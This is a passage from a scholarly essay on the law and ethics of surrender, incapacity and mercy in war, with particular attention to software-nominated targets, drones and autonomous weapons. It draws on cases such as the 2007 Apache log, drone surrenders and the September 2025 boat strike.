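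Lawyers who commented on the log mostly thought the advice was wrong. Claude Bruderlein, who then directed a Harvard program on humanitarian policy, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it was "ridiculous" (*US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents*, 2011). If the log was accurate, he said, the crew and the officer who cleared them to fire were guilty of war crimes, though the lawyer was not. Mark Ellis of the International Bar Association told Channel 4 News that the advice didn't "sound right", that a pilot who thinks someone is surrendering must hold fire, and that the military should investigate. He was also rather impressed that a pilot could consult a lawyer during an attack. Adam Roberts, whom Buchan quotes with approval, called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". He thought troops on the ground can surrender to aircraft, but only if they do so clearly and unequivocally.

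The lawyer's position has some support, however. In a 1992 report to Congress that Buchan cites, the US Defense Department described surrender as an offer by one side and an ability to accept it on the other. Sparrow mentions a similar view held by the military ethicist Stephen Coleman, who says there must be a unit able to take control of the people surrendering. A helicopter crew with no ground troops nearby arguably has no such ability. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, interprets the lawyer's advice to mean that the crew could not effectively receive the surrender.

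As Bruderlein says, the law protects a surrendering man even if his enemy can't hold him. Otherwise, a force that couldn't take prisoners could kill everyone. Michael Cottier, in a commentary that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, explains that the ban on attacking people hors de combat exists to protect them before they come into enemy hands and gain prisoner status. Buchan adds that the rule requires an attacker to refrain from attacking people who surrender, not to detain them. A crew that can't land can therefore comply by not shooting.

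Other helicopter crews accepted surrenders. In a log from January 10, 2007, six weeks earlier, a helicopter fired rockets at a truck, two men got out and surrendered to the aircraft, and troops came and detained them. Another entry that Channel 4 News found records a helicopter team watching a surrendered insurgent until soldiers arrived. Common Dreams (2010) describes a precedent from Vietnam, where groups of North Vietnamese soldiers surrendered to American aircraft to avoid napalm, and the aircrews radioed ground troops to collect them.

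It is clearer that the advice was wrong than that the killings were unlawful. The extracts that the Bureau and Channel 4 News published omit a line that Common Dreams includes, in which the crew reports that the men "got back into truck" and were heading north. Under Article 41 and Rule 47, people who try to escape lose their protection, so the crew might have argued that the men had changed their minds. But the log doesn't record why they drove off. A man who has come out with his hands up may not understand that he has to stay there if nobody tells him what to do next. Submission means following the captor's instructions, and a helicopter crew has few ways of giving any. The advice as recorded also doesn't depend on the men's return to the truck, since by its logic they would have been valid targets even if they had stood still.

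The crew in this case had the capacity to refrain even though it was in the air, although the case is sometimes used to argue otherwise. It met the test of information because it recognized that the men wanted to surrender, and the test of opportunity because it had time to ask for advice and could have held fire. The legal advice was wrong, and perhaps so was the judgment of everyone who acted on it.

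We can't tell from the logs how often crews missed or ignored such signals. In leaked footage that the Bureau matched to a log from July 2004, a man leaves his car with his hands behind his head before an Apache opens fire. The log records one man killed but not the position of his hands.

### Surrenders to drones and robots

Iraqi soldiers surrendered to a drone in 1991, sixteen years before the Apache case. During the Gulf War, American battleships used small Pioneer drones to direct their guns and inspect the damage. The National Air and Space Museum says that several Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, signaled that they wanted to surrender as the *Wisconsin*'s drone made a low pass, and that American ground troops later captured them. The museum calls this the first surrender to an unmanned aircraft.

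Accounts of the surrender conflict. A US Navy fact file states that it "did actually happen" and that the *Wisconsin*'s drone arrived after the *Missouri* had shelled the island. But a Navy history of the war credits the *Missouri*'s drone and reports hundreds of soldiers with white flags. A chronology in HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation* has forty soldiers surrendering to the *Wisconsin*'s drone on February 27 because they thought it was manned, and helicopters with loudspeakers rounding up troops on Faylaka on March 3. Some Iraqis probably did signal to a drone and were taken prisoner, but it would be unwise to say much more about how many there were or what they believed.

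If the usual account is roughly right, the decision to accept the surrender rested with people aboard a ship over the horizon, who watched pictures from the drone's camera and could stop the guns. The Iraqis also knew that they were in danger. According to NAVAIR's *Pioneer plots a course to the Smithsonian*, the crew deliberately flew the drone low so that the soldiers would hear the engine and realize they were targets, and the soldiers waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. The human viewers recognized this as surrender, but a program that looked only for dropped rifles and raised hands might well have missed it.

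In Ukraine, armies now plan for soldiers to surrender to drones. Late in 2022 the Ukrainian military published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to do it. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to the drone above him, its crew dropped him a note telling him to follow it, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade said that it had taken a position in the Kharkiv region, and prisoners with it, using only drones and ground robots. These accounts come largely from the side that took the prisoners, which wanted more Russians to surrender and had no reason to publicize attempts that failed. They do show that an attacker can accept a surrender with nobody on the spot. The instructions also give both sides a shared custom for surrendering, which a man targeted in his bedroom does not have.

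So a person can surrender without a soldier nearby, as long as the signal reaches somebody who can stop the attack. The person surrendering also has to know that there is someone to signal to. At Faylaka and Bakhmut, the people surrendering knew this because of the drone. In the invented case, the phone tracker that places the man at his house can't detect raised hands, and it gives him no sign that anybody is looking for him.

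### The tight leash and the long leash

A man may also surrender after somebody has decided to attack him but before the weapon lands. Sparrow discusses this problem for autonomous weapons, but it arises in any attack that takes time.

Sparrow says that a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it reaches its target quickly after launch and chooses among a few targets that its user is watching at launch. The user can then check for signs of surrender, so the weapon doesn't need to. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a torpedo. An American Mark 48 fired at maximum range may run for as long as 40 minutes, and the enemy ship could surrender in that time. If it did, and nobody could stop the torpedo, he thinks the sinking would be a tragedy but not a war crime. He also thinks the person who fired would not be morally responsible for it, provided that the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given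 no sign of wanting to surrender.

A weapon on a "long leash" travels or waits for a long time, or has wide freedom to pick its own targets. Sparrow's example is an underwater drone sent to attack all military shipping in a large area. Whoever launches it has little idea whether a particular ship has surrendered, and no human checks.

Sparrow is undecided about launching a drone on a long leash. If the risk of hitting a surrendered ship is low enough, perhaps the person who launches the drone may accept responsibility for that risk. But if the attacker owes reasonable care to each person on board, a general calculation that mistakes will be rare may not satisfy that duty. He compares the drone to a mine, which can't recognize surrender either, but finds that this doesn't settle the question because the law bans some mines and permits others. He still feels that it would be wrong to launch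 a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

In the invented case, a reviewer approves the strike at 1:40 and the bomb hits the house at 2:20, an interval that happens to match the torpedo's longest run. A defender of the method could treat approval as the launch, and argue that the man was a lawful target when the reviewer decided and that anything that happened afterwards was bad luck.

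The comparison doesn't work, though. In Sparrow's example the user is observing the ship when he fires, whereas the reviewer has seen only a file. More importantly, nobody can recall the torpedo, but for most of those 40 minutes the crew hasn't dropped the bomb, so the operations officer could still decline to assign the aircraft or the crew could decline to drop. Sparrow's excuse therefore applies at most to the time after release, which may be a few seconds, and not even then if the crew can still steer the bomb into an empty field.

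It makes more sense to treat the release of the bomb as the launch. The leash is then tight if the crew, or someone in contact with the crew, looks at the house just before the bomb drops. If nobody looks, no human has checked whether the man is surrendering, which is what troubles Sparrow about the long leash. In other respects the strike is much better than the underwater drone. The force has chosen one man, someone has considered his particular case, and much less can change in 40 minutes than in several months. A force that keeps approved names on its strike list for weeks loses some of that advantage unless somebody looks again before each strike.

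A defender can add that a man is very unlikely to surrender between 1:40 and 2:20 in the morning. This is surely true, and Sparrow thinks this kind of estimate might justify some uses of a long leash. But the man is unlikely to surrender mainly because he doesn't know that anyone is about to attack him.

### Whether a surprise attack denies quarter

Under the law, bombing a man in his bedroom does not generally count as denying him quarter, even if he never had a chance to surrender. Buchan explains that an attacker has no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender first, however outgunned the enemy may be, because the person who wants to surrender must make that clear. The Defense Department took the same position in its 1992 report to Congress. If attackers had such a duty, every ambush would be a crime.

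There are exceptions. A pilot who parachutes from an aircraft in distress into enemy territory must have a reasonable opportunity to surrender once he lands, unless he is clearly engaging in a hostile act. Where a government controls an area well enough to make arrests, human rights law may also require it to offer surrender before it kills. In 1982 the UN Human Rights Committee faulted Colombia partly because police had killed people without giving them that chance. Buchan finds it unclear when this stricter standard applies in a war against an armed group. He also notes that a person may be so completely in an enemy's power, even without being physically captured, that attacking him is unlawful. Whether a sleeping man could be in that position is more a question of incapacity than of surrender.

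These exceptions do not settle what the ban on denying quarter requires in an ordinary attack. Sparrow asks whether attackers must "safeguard the opportunity to surrender" or only refrain from denying it intentionally and absolutely.

Criminal law largely supports the narrower reading. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to *declare* that no quarter will be given. A commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network extends this to orders and threats, which are also statements by a commander. On this reading, a crew that would have held fire if it had seen the man surrender hasn't denied quarter, even if it had no way of seeing him. Sparrow himself concedes that people who launch a weapon that can't recognize surrender needn't want anyone to be killed while surrendering. They may well wish the weapon were better at recognizing it.

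Supporters of the broader reading can point to the end of Article 40, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *Why “Take No Survivors” Orders Are Prohibited Under International Humanitarian Law* says that the ban covers the way a force fights as well as its orders and threats. A force could adopt such a policy without announcing it, by using methods that nobody could survive by surrendering. The purpose of the rule also favors the broader reading. Surrender saves the lives of those who give up and of soldiers on the winning side who would have died if the fighting had continued, but only if the attacker can respond to it.

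Article 36 raised a related worry in a 2019 policy note on autonomous weapons. If armies deal with a machine's limits by changing what they expect of people near it, those people may have to show that they are not targets, when the attacker should have to show that they are. Anyone who says that the man in the invented case could have come out with his hands up is expecting a sleeping man to show that he is not a target.

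As a claim about the law, however, the broad reading would prohibit too much. If an attacker had to preserve a real chance of surrender in every attack, he could not shell a barracks at night or fire first in an ambush, and states plainly regard both as lawful. The accepted rule that an attacker need not offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking would also have very little effect.

A position between these two is more defensible. A force may attack without warning, but it may not arrange its attacks so that a surrender would make no difference. This fits the wording of Article 40 and explains why ambushes are lawful, since soldiers who spring one must stop shooting at anyone they see surrender. It isn't settled law, but it distinguishes cases that should be treated differently. If the crew has orders to drop the bomb even if the man walks out with his hands raised, the force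 is denying quarter on any reading. If a drone is filming the house and the commander has told its operators to ignore whatever people outside do, he comes close to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If the force has no camera available, it may have taken too few precautions, but it hasn't denied quarter.

On this view, a strike on an unaware man at home does not deny quarter merely because it surprises him. But the ban on denying quarter still applies after the first bomb. If he survives and comes out of the rubble with his hands up, the crew may not bomb him again, so a force that plans a second strike needs someone who can see whether he is surrendering.

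## Wounds, sleep and leaving the fight

Surrender protects a man only if he can get his attacker's attention. The law also protects an unconscious man, but he can't signal, so his life depends on somebody else noticing his condition.

### What counts as incapacity

Article 41(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I protects a person who "has been rendered unconscious or is otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness" and is therefore unable to defend himself. As with surrender, he loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

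A wounded or sick fighter is protected from attack only if he is unable to defend himself. One with a bandaged arm who can still fire a rifle remains a lawful target, and so does one who has the flu but is standing guard. If he is unable to defend himself, it doesn't matter whether the cause was a bullet or a fever, or whether his rifle is still lying next to him. Article 36 includes shipwreck in its list of conditions that leave a person defenseless. A man in the water may be healthy, but he is about as helpless as a casualty on land. The Case Matrix Network, which catalogs the evidence that prosecutors need, puts shipwrecked people under the same heading as the wounded and sick.

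Incapacity can be hard to recognize. The ICRC notes that a wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently in unbearable pain, or move toward the enemy's lines to surrender and get treatment. From a distance, a soldier moving toward the enemy's lines to surrender could easily look like an attacker. One crawling away from them may be escaping or looking for a medic.

Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that the law protects more people than armies usually assume. They imagine a tank column meeting an Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no radio, and they haven't surrendered. Since they can't harm the tanks or anyone else, Umbrello and Wood think the tank crews could reasonably regard them as hors de combat, or out of the fight. If foot soldiers were walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis could kill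 some of them and would be lawful targets. On this view, whether a man is hors de combat depends on what he and his enemy can do to each other, so nobody can judge it by looking at him alone.

This would stretch the law a long way. Umbrello and Wood accept that an army may bomb a train carrying tank crews to a distant front, and they admit they have no direct answer to this objection. Their test also gives little protection to the man in the invented case. He can't hurt the aircraft above his house, but he could shoot at soldiers the next day, just as the tank crews could.

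### Why a sleeping fighter remains a target

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015, updated 2016) says that combatants remain lawful targets while they are waiting in line for food, relaxing or asleep. It attributes an armed force's hostile intent to all its members, and points out that the force can give any of them a combat role at any time. It applies the same reasoning to armed groups.

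The ICRC's official commentary on the Additional Protocols has passages that support both sides. The manual quotes one saying that members of armed forces or armed groups "may be attacked at any time". But Umbrello and Wood quote another, on Article 41, which counts a "defenseless" enemy as out of the fight even if he hasn't put down his weapons. A man asleep under an armed drone seems fairly defenseless. He is arguably also "in the power of an adverse Party", a separate ground for protection under Article 41.

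The two passages are easier to reconcile if "defenseless" describes someone who has lost the means to resist, rather than someone who has merely been surprised. The commentary's example of being in an enemy's power involves land forces with enough firepower to force their opponents to stop fighting. An aircraft crew can kill a sleeping man, but they can't force him to do anything while he doesn't know they are there. The wording on incapacity doesn't cover him either. He is unconscious in the everyday sense, but nothing has "rendered" him so, and he is neither wounded nor sick.

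### Whether sleep really differs from unconsciousness

It is harder to say why the law should treat the two conditions differently. In *Targeting the Sleeping Soldier*, Kaufman starts from the common view that killing in war is a form of self-defense. In peacetime, people may kill in self-defense only when a threat is imminent, so courts have tended to reject self-defense pleas from women who killed violent husbands while the men slept. If soldiers had to meet this standard, most killing in war would be unjustified.

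Kaufman replies that imminence is not a moral requirement. A state that claims a monopoly on force tells people who feel threatened to call the police, and lets them defend themselves only when there is no time to call. Soldiers have no higher authority to call on, so they may kill a sleeping enemy who will probably be a threat tomorrow, as long as killing him is necessary.

Kaufman rejects the philosopher Jeff McMahan's alternative view that a soldier asleep in a country he has invaded is still attacking it, much as a writer who gets up to make tea is still writing an essay. Kaufman thinks this stretches the idea of an imminent threat too far. *Spare Not a Naked Soldier* (Zając 2022) defends a similar idea without relying on imminence. Nobody can fight a war without sleeping, so for Zając a soldier who sleeps is maintaining a military asset, as he does when he cleans his gun. He does not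 give up fighting by going to bed, and Zając calls him a "reliably recurrent threat".

These arguments explain fairly well why an army may attack a sleeping soldier, but they don't explain why it may not attack an unconscious one. Suppose a blast knocks out a soldier who will come round in ten minutes, while his comrade is asleep in a dugout and won't wake for six hours. The unconscious man will be dangerous sooner, but the law protects only him. Umbrello and Wood cite the contrast between sleep and unconsciousness as a sign that the law here isn't fully coherent.

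Zając's red light suggests a better explanation. People sleep in the course of fighting a war, whereas a serious wound or illness interrupts the fighting. This would explain why the law protects the sick as well as the wounded, regardless of how soon they will recover. There is also a practical reason for the difference. If sleep gave protection, armies could hardly attack at night, and a unit could make itself immune by sleeping, whereas very few soldiers would have themselves knocked unconscious to gain protection.

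So armies can still accept the distinction as a rule, but it is less convincing as a judgment about the two men, who are equally helpless now and may be equally dangerous next week.

The rule protecting the wounded is often impossible to apply from the air. A phone tracker cannot distinguish a man asleep in bed from a man lying in bed with a fractured skull, and a camera probably cannot either, if it can see them at all. An attacker who bombs the injured man may well have broken no rule, because nobody could have expected him to recognize the injury. But the strike fails the test of information, because the law treats the injury as a decisive reason to spare the man, and nobody who might have acted on it could learn of it.

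Zając's argument is also stronger for regular soldiers than for members of armed groups. He says that a soldier who puts on a uniform declares that he will follow orders, and that past wars show most soldiers do. A man whom software picks out because of his phone contacts has made no such declaration, so an attacker can be confident that the man will fight in the future only if the attacker is confident that he belongs to the group.

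### Quitting an armed group

A member of an armed group can stop being a lawful target by leaving the group, even if he is healthy and awake. Whether he was a target before he left depends on his role. Under the ICRC's test of *continuous combat function*, he becomes targetable when the group gives him a lasting job that involves fighting, preparing attacks or commanding them. If the group has trained and equipped him for this job, he may be targetable before his first attack. People who only recruit, raise money or write propaganda remain civilians, even if the group depends on them.

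A fighter loses his combat function when he gives up that role for good. In the ICRC's view, he can show this without announcing it, by keeping away from the group and returning to civilian life, or by moving permanently into purely political or administrative work.

The Pentagon's manual defines membership more broadly and makes it harder to end. It counts people as members if they do work like that of support troops in a regular army, which might include a man who only delivers supplies. Under the manual, an attacker may not target someone whose association with the group "has clearly been severed", but he has to show the opposing forces that he has left. He might formally renounce the group, for example by filing paperwork, or join a reconciliation program and swear loyalty to the government. The time since he was last active counts only alongside other signs that he has left. The manual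 also cites an account of the German federal prosecutor's decision on a 2009 air attack near Kunduz, Afghanistan. That decision held that fighters become civilians again only if they "clearly and irrevocably renounce" their function.

This position has some merit. A fighter knows whether he has quit, but his enemy can only guess, and armed groups work hard to conceal who belongs to them. If fighters could easily claim to have quit, they could resign after every attack and rejoin before the next.

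But few clandestine groups have a formal way to resign. If a man tells the enemy that he has left, the enemy may arrest him and his former group may shoot him as a traitor. He also has little reason to clear his name unless he knows that he is on a list. Both the ICRC and Article 36 emphasize the rule that an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian, and the demand is hard to reconcile with that rule. Defenders of the manual could answer that there is no doubt about a man who was certainly a member last year. That answer would be reasonable a week after he was last seen with the group, but much less so after a year of ordinary work.

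A fairer standard would judge attackers by what they could reasonably have found out, as Article 41 does with surrender. An army that knows nothing about a man's life since he was last seen with a weapon may need him to come forward to show that he has quit. But an army that has a year of his phone records, and can use them to nominate him as a target, should also notice when they show that he has gone to work every day for six months and called nobody in the group.

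### When information about status goes out of date

If a person's status was recorded correctly but has since changed, a reviewer who carefully checks the original evidence will find nothing wrong with it, unlike when someone has confused two cousins.

Software that scores people on past contacts can keep nominating a man after he has left an armed group. Suppose it averages his monthly contacts with known fighters over the past 12 months and nominates anyone whose average is 12 or more. A man who has had 20 contacts a month leaves the group and has none from then on. His average is still above 13 after four months and falls below 12 only after the fifth, so the software nominates him until then. If some of the fighters are his relatives and he keeps calling them, his average may never fall below 12. Averaging over a shorter period would clear him sooner, but it would also clear active fighters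 who had stayed off the phone for a few weeks. A commander who worries mostly about failing to identify fighters will prefer the longer period.

A hospital stay could give a man a higher target score than he had while fighting, if the program counts time spent near known fighters. When he is lying badly wounded in a ward with other casualties from his unit, his phone is close to theirs all day.

Detention may have no effect on the score. When a rival force or another branch of the attacker's own government arrests a man, his phone may stop transmitting and his last score may remain in place. If his brother starts using the phone, the tracker will show the wanted man at home. A man in the attacker's own custody is fully protected, but the targeting staff will learn where he is only if they receive the prison's records.

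An army can detect many departures and detentions by updating its data more often and connecting its databases, but it won't know about a wound from an hour ago unless somebody is watching or has reported it. Article 36 doubts that sensors alone could solve this problem, because deciding whether someone is hors de combat requires judgments about the circumstances that are hard to reduce to data.

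The ICRC raises a similar problem with autonomous weapons. It thinks commanders should use them only against targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike, which makes it difficult or impossible to use them lawfully against people. A reviewer who approves an attack on one known man also has to predict what condition the man will be in when the bomb lands, unless somebody looks again before the strike.

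After the first strike, men who were lawful targets a minute earlier may be unconscious, bleeding or in the water. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons that can't recognize when people have been incapacitated could hit them again, and that using such weapons widely might amount to denying quarter. In one recent case, people were watching after the first strike and had plenty of time.

### The boat strike of September 2, 2025

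On September 2, 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. Two of the eleven people aboard survived the first strike, and a second strike killed them. Most of what became public about their deaths came from lawmakers and officials who had seen a video of the attack in closed briefings that December.

The press accounts of those briefings do not indicate that AI nominated the boat or anyone on it. The Washington Post reported that SEAL Team 6, a Navy special operations unit, collected the intelligence and did the targeting.

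Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told lawmakers that all 11 people were on an approved list of military targets and that intelligence officials had confirmed their identities, according to NBC reporting relayed in The Independent's *Admiral tells lawmakers that all 11 people on alleged drug boat*. Common Dreams, also relying on NBC, reported that Bradley said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the men killed because they were on the list. Humans apparently chose the names, but the case resembles a strike from a machine-generated list because officials had settled who the targets were before anyone fired.

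The New York Times (2025) reported that the two survivors climbed onto the overturned hull and waved at something overhead. It also reported that the video shown to Congress was much clearer than the one the government had released. Some viewers thought the men might be surrendering, while others thought they had seen an aircraft and wanted rescue. One source in CBS News' *Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack* thought they could have been trying to wave off another strike. Military officers suggested that the men were calling other traffickers to collect them, although officials at the briefings said no other boat or unknown aircraft was in visual range. It was also unclear whether the survivors knew the explosion had been an attack.

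The survivors were on the wreckage for about 45 minutes, according to The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025), or 30 to 60 minutes, according to PBS News Hour. Officials knew there were survivors, according to two people cited in WCCB Charlotte's *Admiral tells lawmakers there was no ‘kill them all’ order*. The Pentagon had contingency plans for survivors, a source told ABC News (*New details emerge about controversial Sept. 2 strike on alleged drug boat*, 2025). Bradley ordered the second strike, so he could presumably have waited. The force therefore passed both tests fairly comfortably, since it had information that might have been a reason to stop and the time and authority to act on it.

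Officials and their supporters argued that the two men were still combatants. Republican Senator Tom Cotton said they were trying to turn over a boat full of drugs "so they could stay in the fight". PBS News Hour summarized an official account in which a rescue boat was approaching. Bradley was expected to argue that the men were legitimate targets because drugs were probably still aboard, according to a BBC report archived by Airwars.

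Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said he saw two people "in clear distress without any means of locomotion". If he was right and the laws of war applied, the men were shipwrecked and killing them was probably a war crime. Other details support his account. The second strike came before the men could right the boat, according to lawmakers in The Washington Post's *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say*. PBS reported that Representative Adam Smith, also a Democrat, said the men had sent no distress call or other communication.

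The military also argued that it needed to sink the vessel, which would make the boat the target and the men on it incidental. This argument isn't absurd, because lawyers disagree about whether the rule against excessive civilian harm also protects enemies who are hors de combat. But it holds only if destroying the overturned hull at once, with two men on top of it, offered a military advantage that the force would have lost by picking them up first. No such advantage appears in the published accounts.

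All these arguments assume that there was an armed conflict. Only in October, a month after the strike, did the Trump administration disclose that the president had "determined" that the United States was in one with drug cartels. The Times reported that a wide range of legal experts rejected this, and Matthew Waxman, a former Pentagon official who teaches law at Columbia, called the idea "legally absurd". Sources who described Bradley's testimony to CNN (2025) said the boat was apparently going to transfer its drugs to a larger vessel bound for Suriname. If there was no armed conflict, nobody aboard was a combatant, the list was not permission to kill them, and the first strike was as hard to justify as the second.

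Critics of the second strike have the better argument, even if there was an armed conflict. The official account treats delivering cocaine as a way of fighting, so saving the cargo becomes a hostile act. By that reasoning, almost anything the survivors did to stay alive would count as hostile, including climbing onto the hull and waving for help. A wounded soldier who shouts for a medic also hopes to get back to his own side, but he remains protected from attack. The survivors would lose that protection if there were clear evidence that they were fighting or escaping, but a wave is too ambiguous to show either.

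It is less clear what Bradley's orders allowed. The Post had reported that Hegseth gave a spoken order to kill everybody aboard, but several lawmakers said Bradley denied receiving one. According to the Times, the order was to sink the boat, destroy the drugs and kill the people transporting them, and Bradley said it would not have required killing survivors in all circumstances. Even so, an order like this makes it easy to see killing survivors as part of completing the task.

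Better pictures or another half hour would probably not have saved the two men. The Times observed that people who accepted the administration's case for the whole campaign were also more likely to accept its reasons for killing the survivors. They could see the men's waving as a call to other traffickers, while people who rejected that case saw shipwrecked men asking for help.

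## Sparing or capturing someone who may lawfully be killed

If the two men on the overturned boat counted as shipwrecked, the law required the force to leave them alive, so a commander who did so would have been fulfilling a duty rather than showing mercy. Zając defines mercy narrowly, as a decision to spare an enemy combatant whom one may otherwise kill or injure.

Several other reasons for not firing look like mercy. A soldier who holds fire because an enemy has raised his hands is obeying the law. A sniper who lets an enemy pass because a shot would reveal his position is making a tactical choice. A pilot who turns back because children are playing next to the target is protecting the children, not the target. Real decisions often mix these motives, and some famous stories of mercy also involve other motives.

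### Soldiers who held fire

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the starting point for much later writing on the ethics of war, retells five stories from soldiers' letters and memoirs. Walzer calls them cases of "naked soldiers" because in one of them the enemy was taking a bath.

During the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German soldier through a telescopic sight, about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting him, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who was a better shot and killed him. Graves's reluctance therefore didn't save the German or put his own side at a disadvantage.

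The poet Wilfred Owen described a false alarm in 1917. His unit lined a bank with bayonets fixed and saw a single German running toward them, head down and arms stretched out as if he were about to dive. Nobody fired, because "he looked too funny". They soon took him prisoner, so holding their fire did them no harm either.

In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed man, probably a messenger, run along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers, though he admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. Sparing the man risked letting a message get through. At Anzio, in Italy, Raleigh Trevelyan saw a German wander across his line of fire at sunrise like a sleepwalker, and told his companion to scare the man away. A sergeant objected that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

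Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, crept up at night to a spot overlooking the Austrian trenches, and in the morning he watched the men drink coffee. He was aiming at a young officer when the officer lit a cigarette. Lussu believed the war was justified and that he had a duty to fire, but he decided that killing a man alone like that would be murder. His corporal also refused to shoot. The officer could then go on leading men against Lussu's own.

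Walzer does not think any of these enemies had regained a right to life. He calls the refusals acts of kindness in which soldiers did "less than is permitted". Each soldier stopped because he saw an enemy doing something ordinary or absurd just before he would have fired. An intelligence file is unlikely to include details of this kind, such as a man holding up his trousers.

Some people in the nineteenth century tried to make mercy toward sentries a rule. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army, for example, forbade soldiers to fire on sentries and outposts except to drive them in. Walzer thinks arrangements like this never last, because they favor the larger and better-equipped army and the weaker side refuses to accept them. A rule that protected fighters in their homes would probably fail too, because it would favor the side that lives among civilians and the side with the aircraft would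 reject it.

A general can show mercy on a much larger scale. In April 1865, as the Confederates were abandoning Richmond, the Union commander Ulysses S. Grant saw their army escaping across a bridge and chose not to bring up artillery. Zając, citing Ron Chernow's biography, quotes Grant's explanation that he "had not the heart" to fire on so many beaten men and hoped to capture them soon. Grant acted partly from mercy and partly because he expected to win anyway. Over the following week, the troops he spared fought his men in some of the most desperate battles of the war. Grant worried throughout that they would get away and become guerrillas, and Zając thinks only great effort, luck and other people's decisions prevented it.

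Scharre's story comes from his service in Afghanistan. His small unit was watching a village where the Taliban were active, and a child of about six was spotting for them. As Zając tells it, the soldiers could either kill the child or fail in their mission and risk an attack by a force that might overwhelm them. They refused to treat killing the child as an option.

The child may well have been a lawful target. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and sends targeting information to an attacking air force by phone would probably count as taking a direct part in the fighting. The test is what someone does, so a six-year-old could meet it. Even so, hardly anyone would conclude that Scharre's unit should have fired.

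### Zając's case against mercy

Zając thinks mercy is the only argument from dignity that doesn't reduce to another kind of argument, but he thinks people greatly overrate it.

1. An objection based on dignity must show that attackers owe enemy fighters something beyond what the laws of war already require. Most such objections turn out to be complaints about breaking the law, or about bad consequences. Mercy is a real addition.
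2. People admire mercy largely because merciful soldiers also tend to treat civilians, prisoners and the wounded well. To judge mercy by itself, we have to leave this out.
3. A spared fighter usually goes on fighting. The soldier who spares him therefore puts his own comrades at risk and makes victory slightly less likely.
4. A general like Grant can estimate that risk and has the legal authority to impose it on his troops. A private usually cannot do the first and may not do the second.
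5. If the war is just, victory is morally valuable, so mercy by low-ranking soldiers probably does more harm than good on average. If the war is unjust, they shouldn't be fighting at all.

The second step works better for autonomous weapons than for human reviewers. Zając says human troops may be psychologically unable to follow the law fully while never showing mercy, and machines have no such psychology, but the reviewer in the invented case is human. If he spends months approving names and never has a chance to spare anyone, he might become careless about the people he must legally protect. Zając's premise gives an army some reason to worry about this, though it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

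The fifth step has a gap because a soldier who is already fighting in an unjust war still has to decide whether to shoot the man in the bath, and telling him he should have refused to fight doesn't help him decide. For him, sparing the man is plainly better. Since the two sides in a war can't both be right to fight each other, at least one army in every war is in this position. Anyone asking whether armies in general should preserve the chance of mercy therefore can't assume that an army is right to fight.

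Zając also says little about the size of the risk. A soldier who fires will probably kill someone, whereas a soldier who holds fire only creates some chance that a comrade will die later. Suppose a junior fighter has a one in 50 chance of killing someone before the war ends or he is captured. Sparing 50 such men would then save 50 lives and lead to one death, on average. The one in 50 figure is invented, but if an armed group kills fewer people than it has members, its average member kills fewer than one person.

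Zając could answer that the lives don't count equally, since the fighter has made himself a threat and the comrade has done nothing wrong. He could add that a longer war kills people on both sides. These replies are good if the spared man is a committed fighter, and better if he is a commander or bomb-maker, who may be responsible for dozens of deaths. They are less convincing if he only carries messages, and they depend on how responsible the spared man is for being a threat at all.

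Zając makes some concession for the many fighters who never chose to fight. In the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides, huge numbers of men were conscripted and faced severe punishment if they refused. He accepts that it made sense to spare a conscript who posed no immediate threat, especially as the habit could grow into a local truce that saved lives on both sides. Even in a just war, he thinks, soldiers have more reason to spare an enemy the more heavily his own side coerced him. But coercion is at best an excuse for fighting in an unjust war, and even an innocent conscript is no more innocent than the soldier who will have to face him again if he is spared.

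Zając calls people "slave soldiers" if they fight only because someone has credibly threatened to kill them and their families. He regards them and child soldiers as wholly innocent, and he accepts that sparing them may do more good than harm. He also thinks machines could help, because an army that sends robots isn't weighing a child's life against the lives of its own troops, so it can try much harder to capture the child.

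An aircrew above the hypothetical man's house is nearly as safe as the owner of a robot. Sparing him could still endanger the soldiers on the ground whom he might fight tomorrow, and Zając's argument concerns those soldiers. Distance lets the aircrew wait tonight at little risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the soldiers if the man is let go for good.

Junior members of armed groups are a more common case than child soldiers, and AI tools make it practical to search for them individually. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 (reprinted in To Vima) on an Israeli task force that keeps a list of thousands of people who planned or joined the October 7, 2023, attack and is assigned to kill or capture them all. Agents search videos with facial recognition software and use intercepted calls and phone location data to work out who did what. One man on the list had driven a tractor through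 the border fence. Nearly two years later, an airstrike killed him as he walked down a narrow street in Gaza.

According to a security official, Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, gave priority to targets whose deaths could console families. Israel says that since the ceasefire of October 2025 it has killed people who posed a threat, for example by approaching the front lines. Where they did pose a threat, Zając's argument applies. But it doesn't support commanders who single out a minor participant because his death will comfort people, since their reason for killing him isn't any harm he would do if spared.

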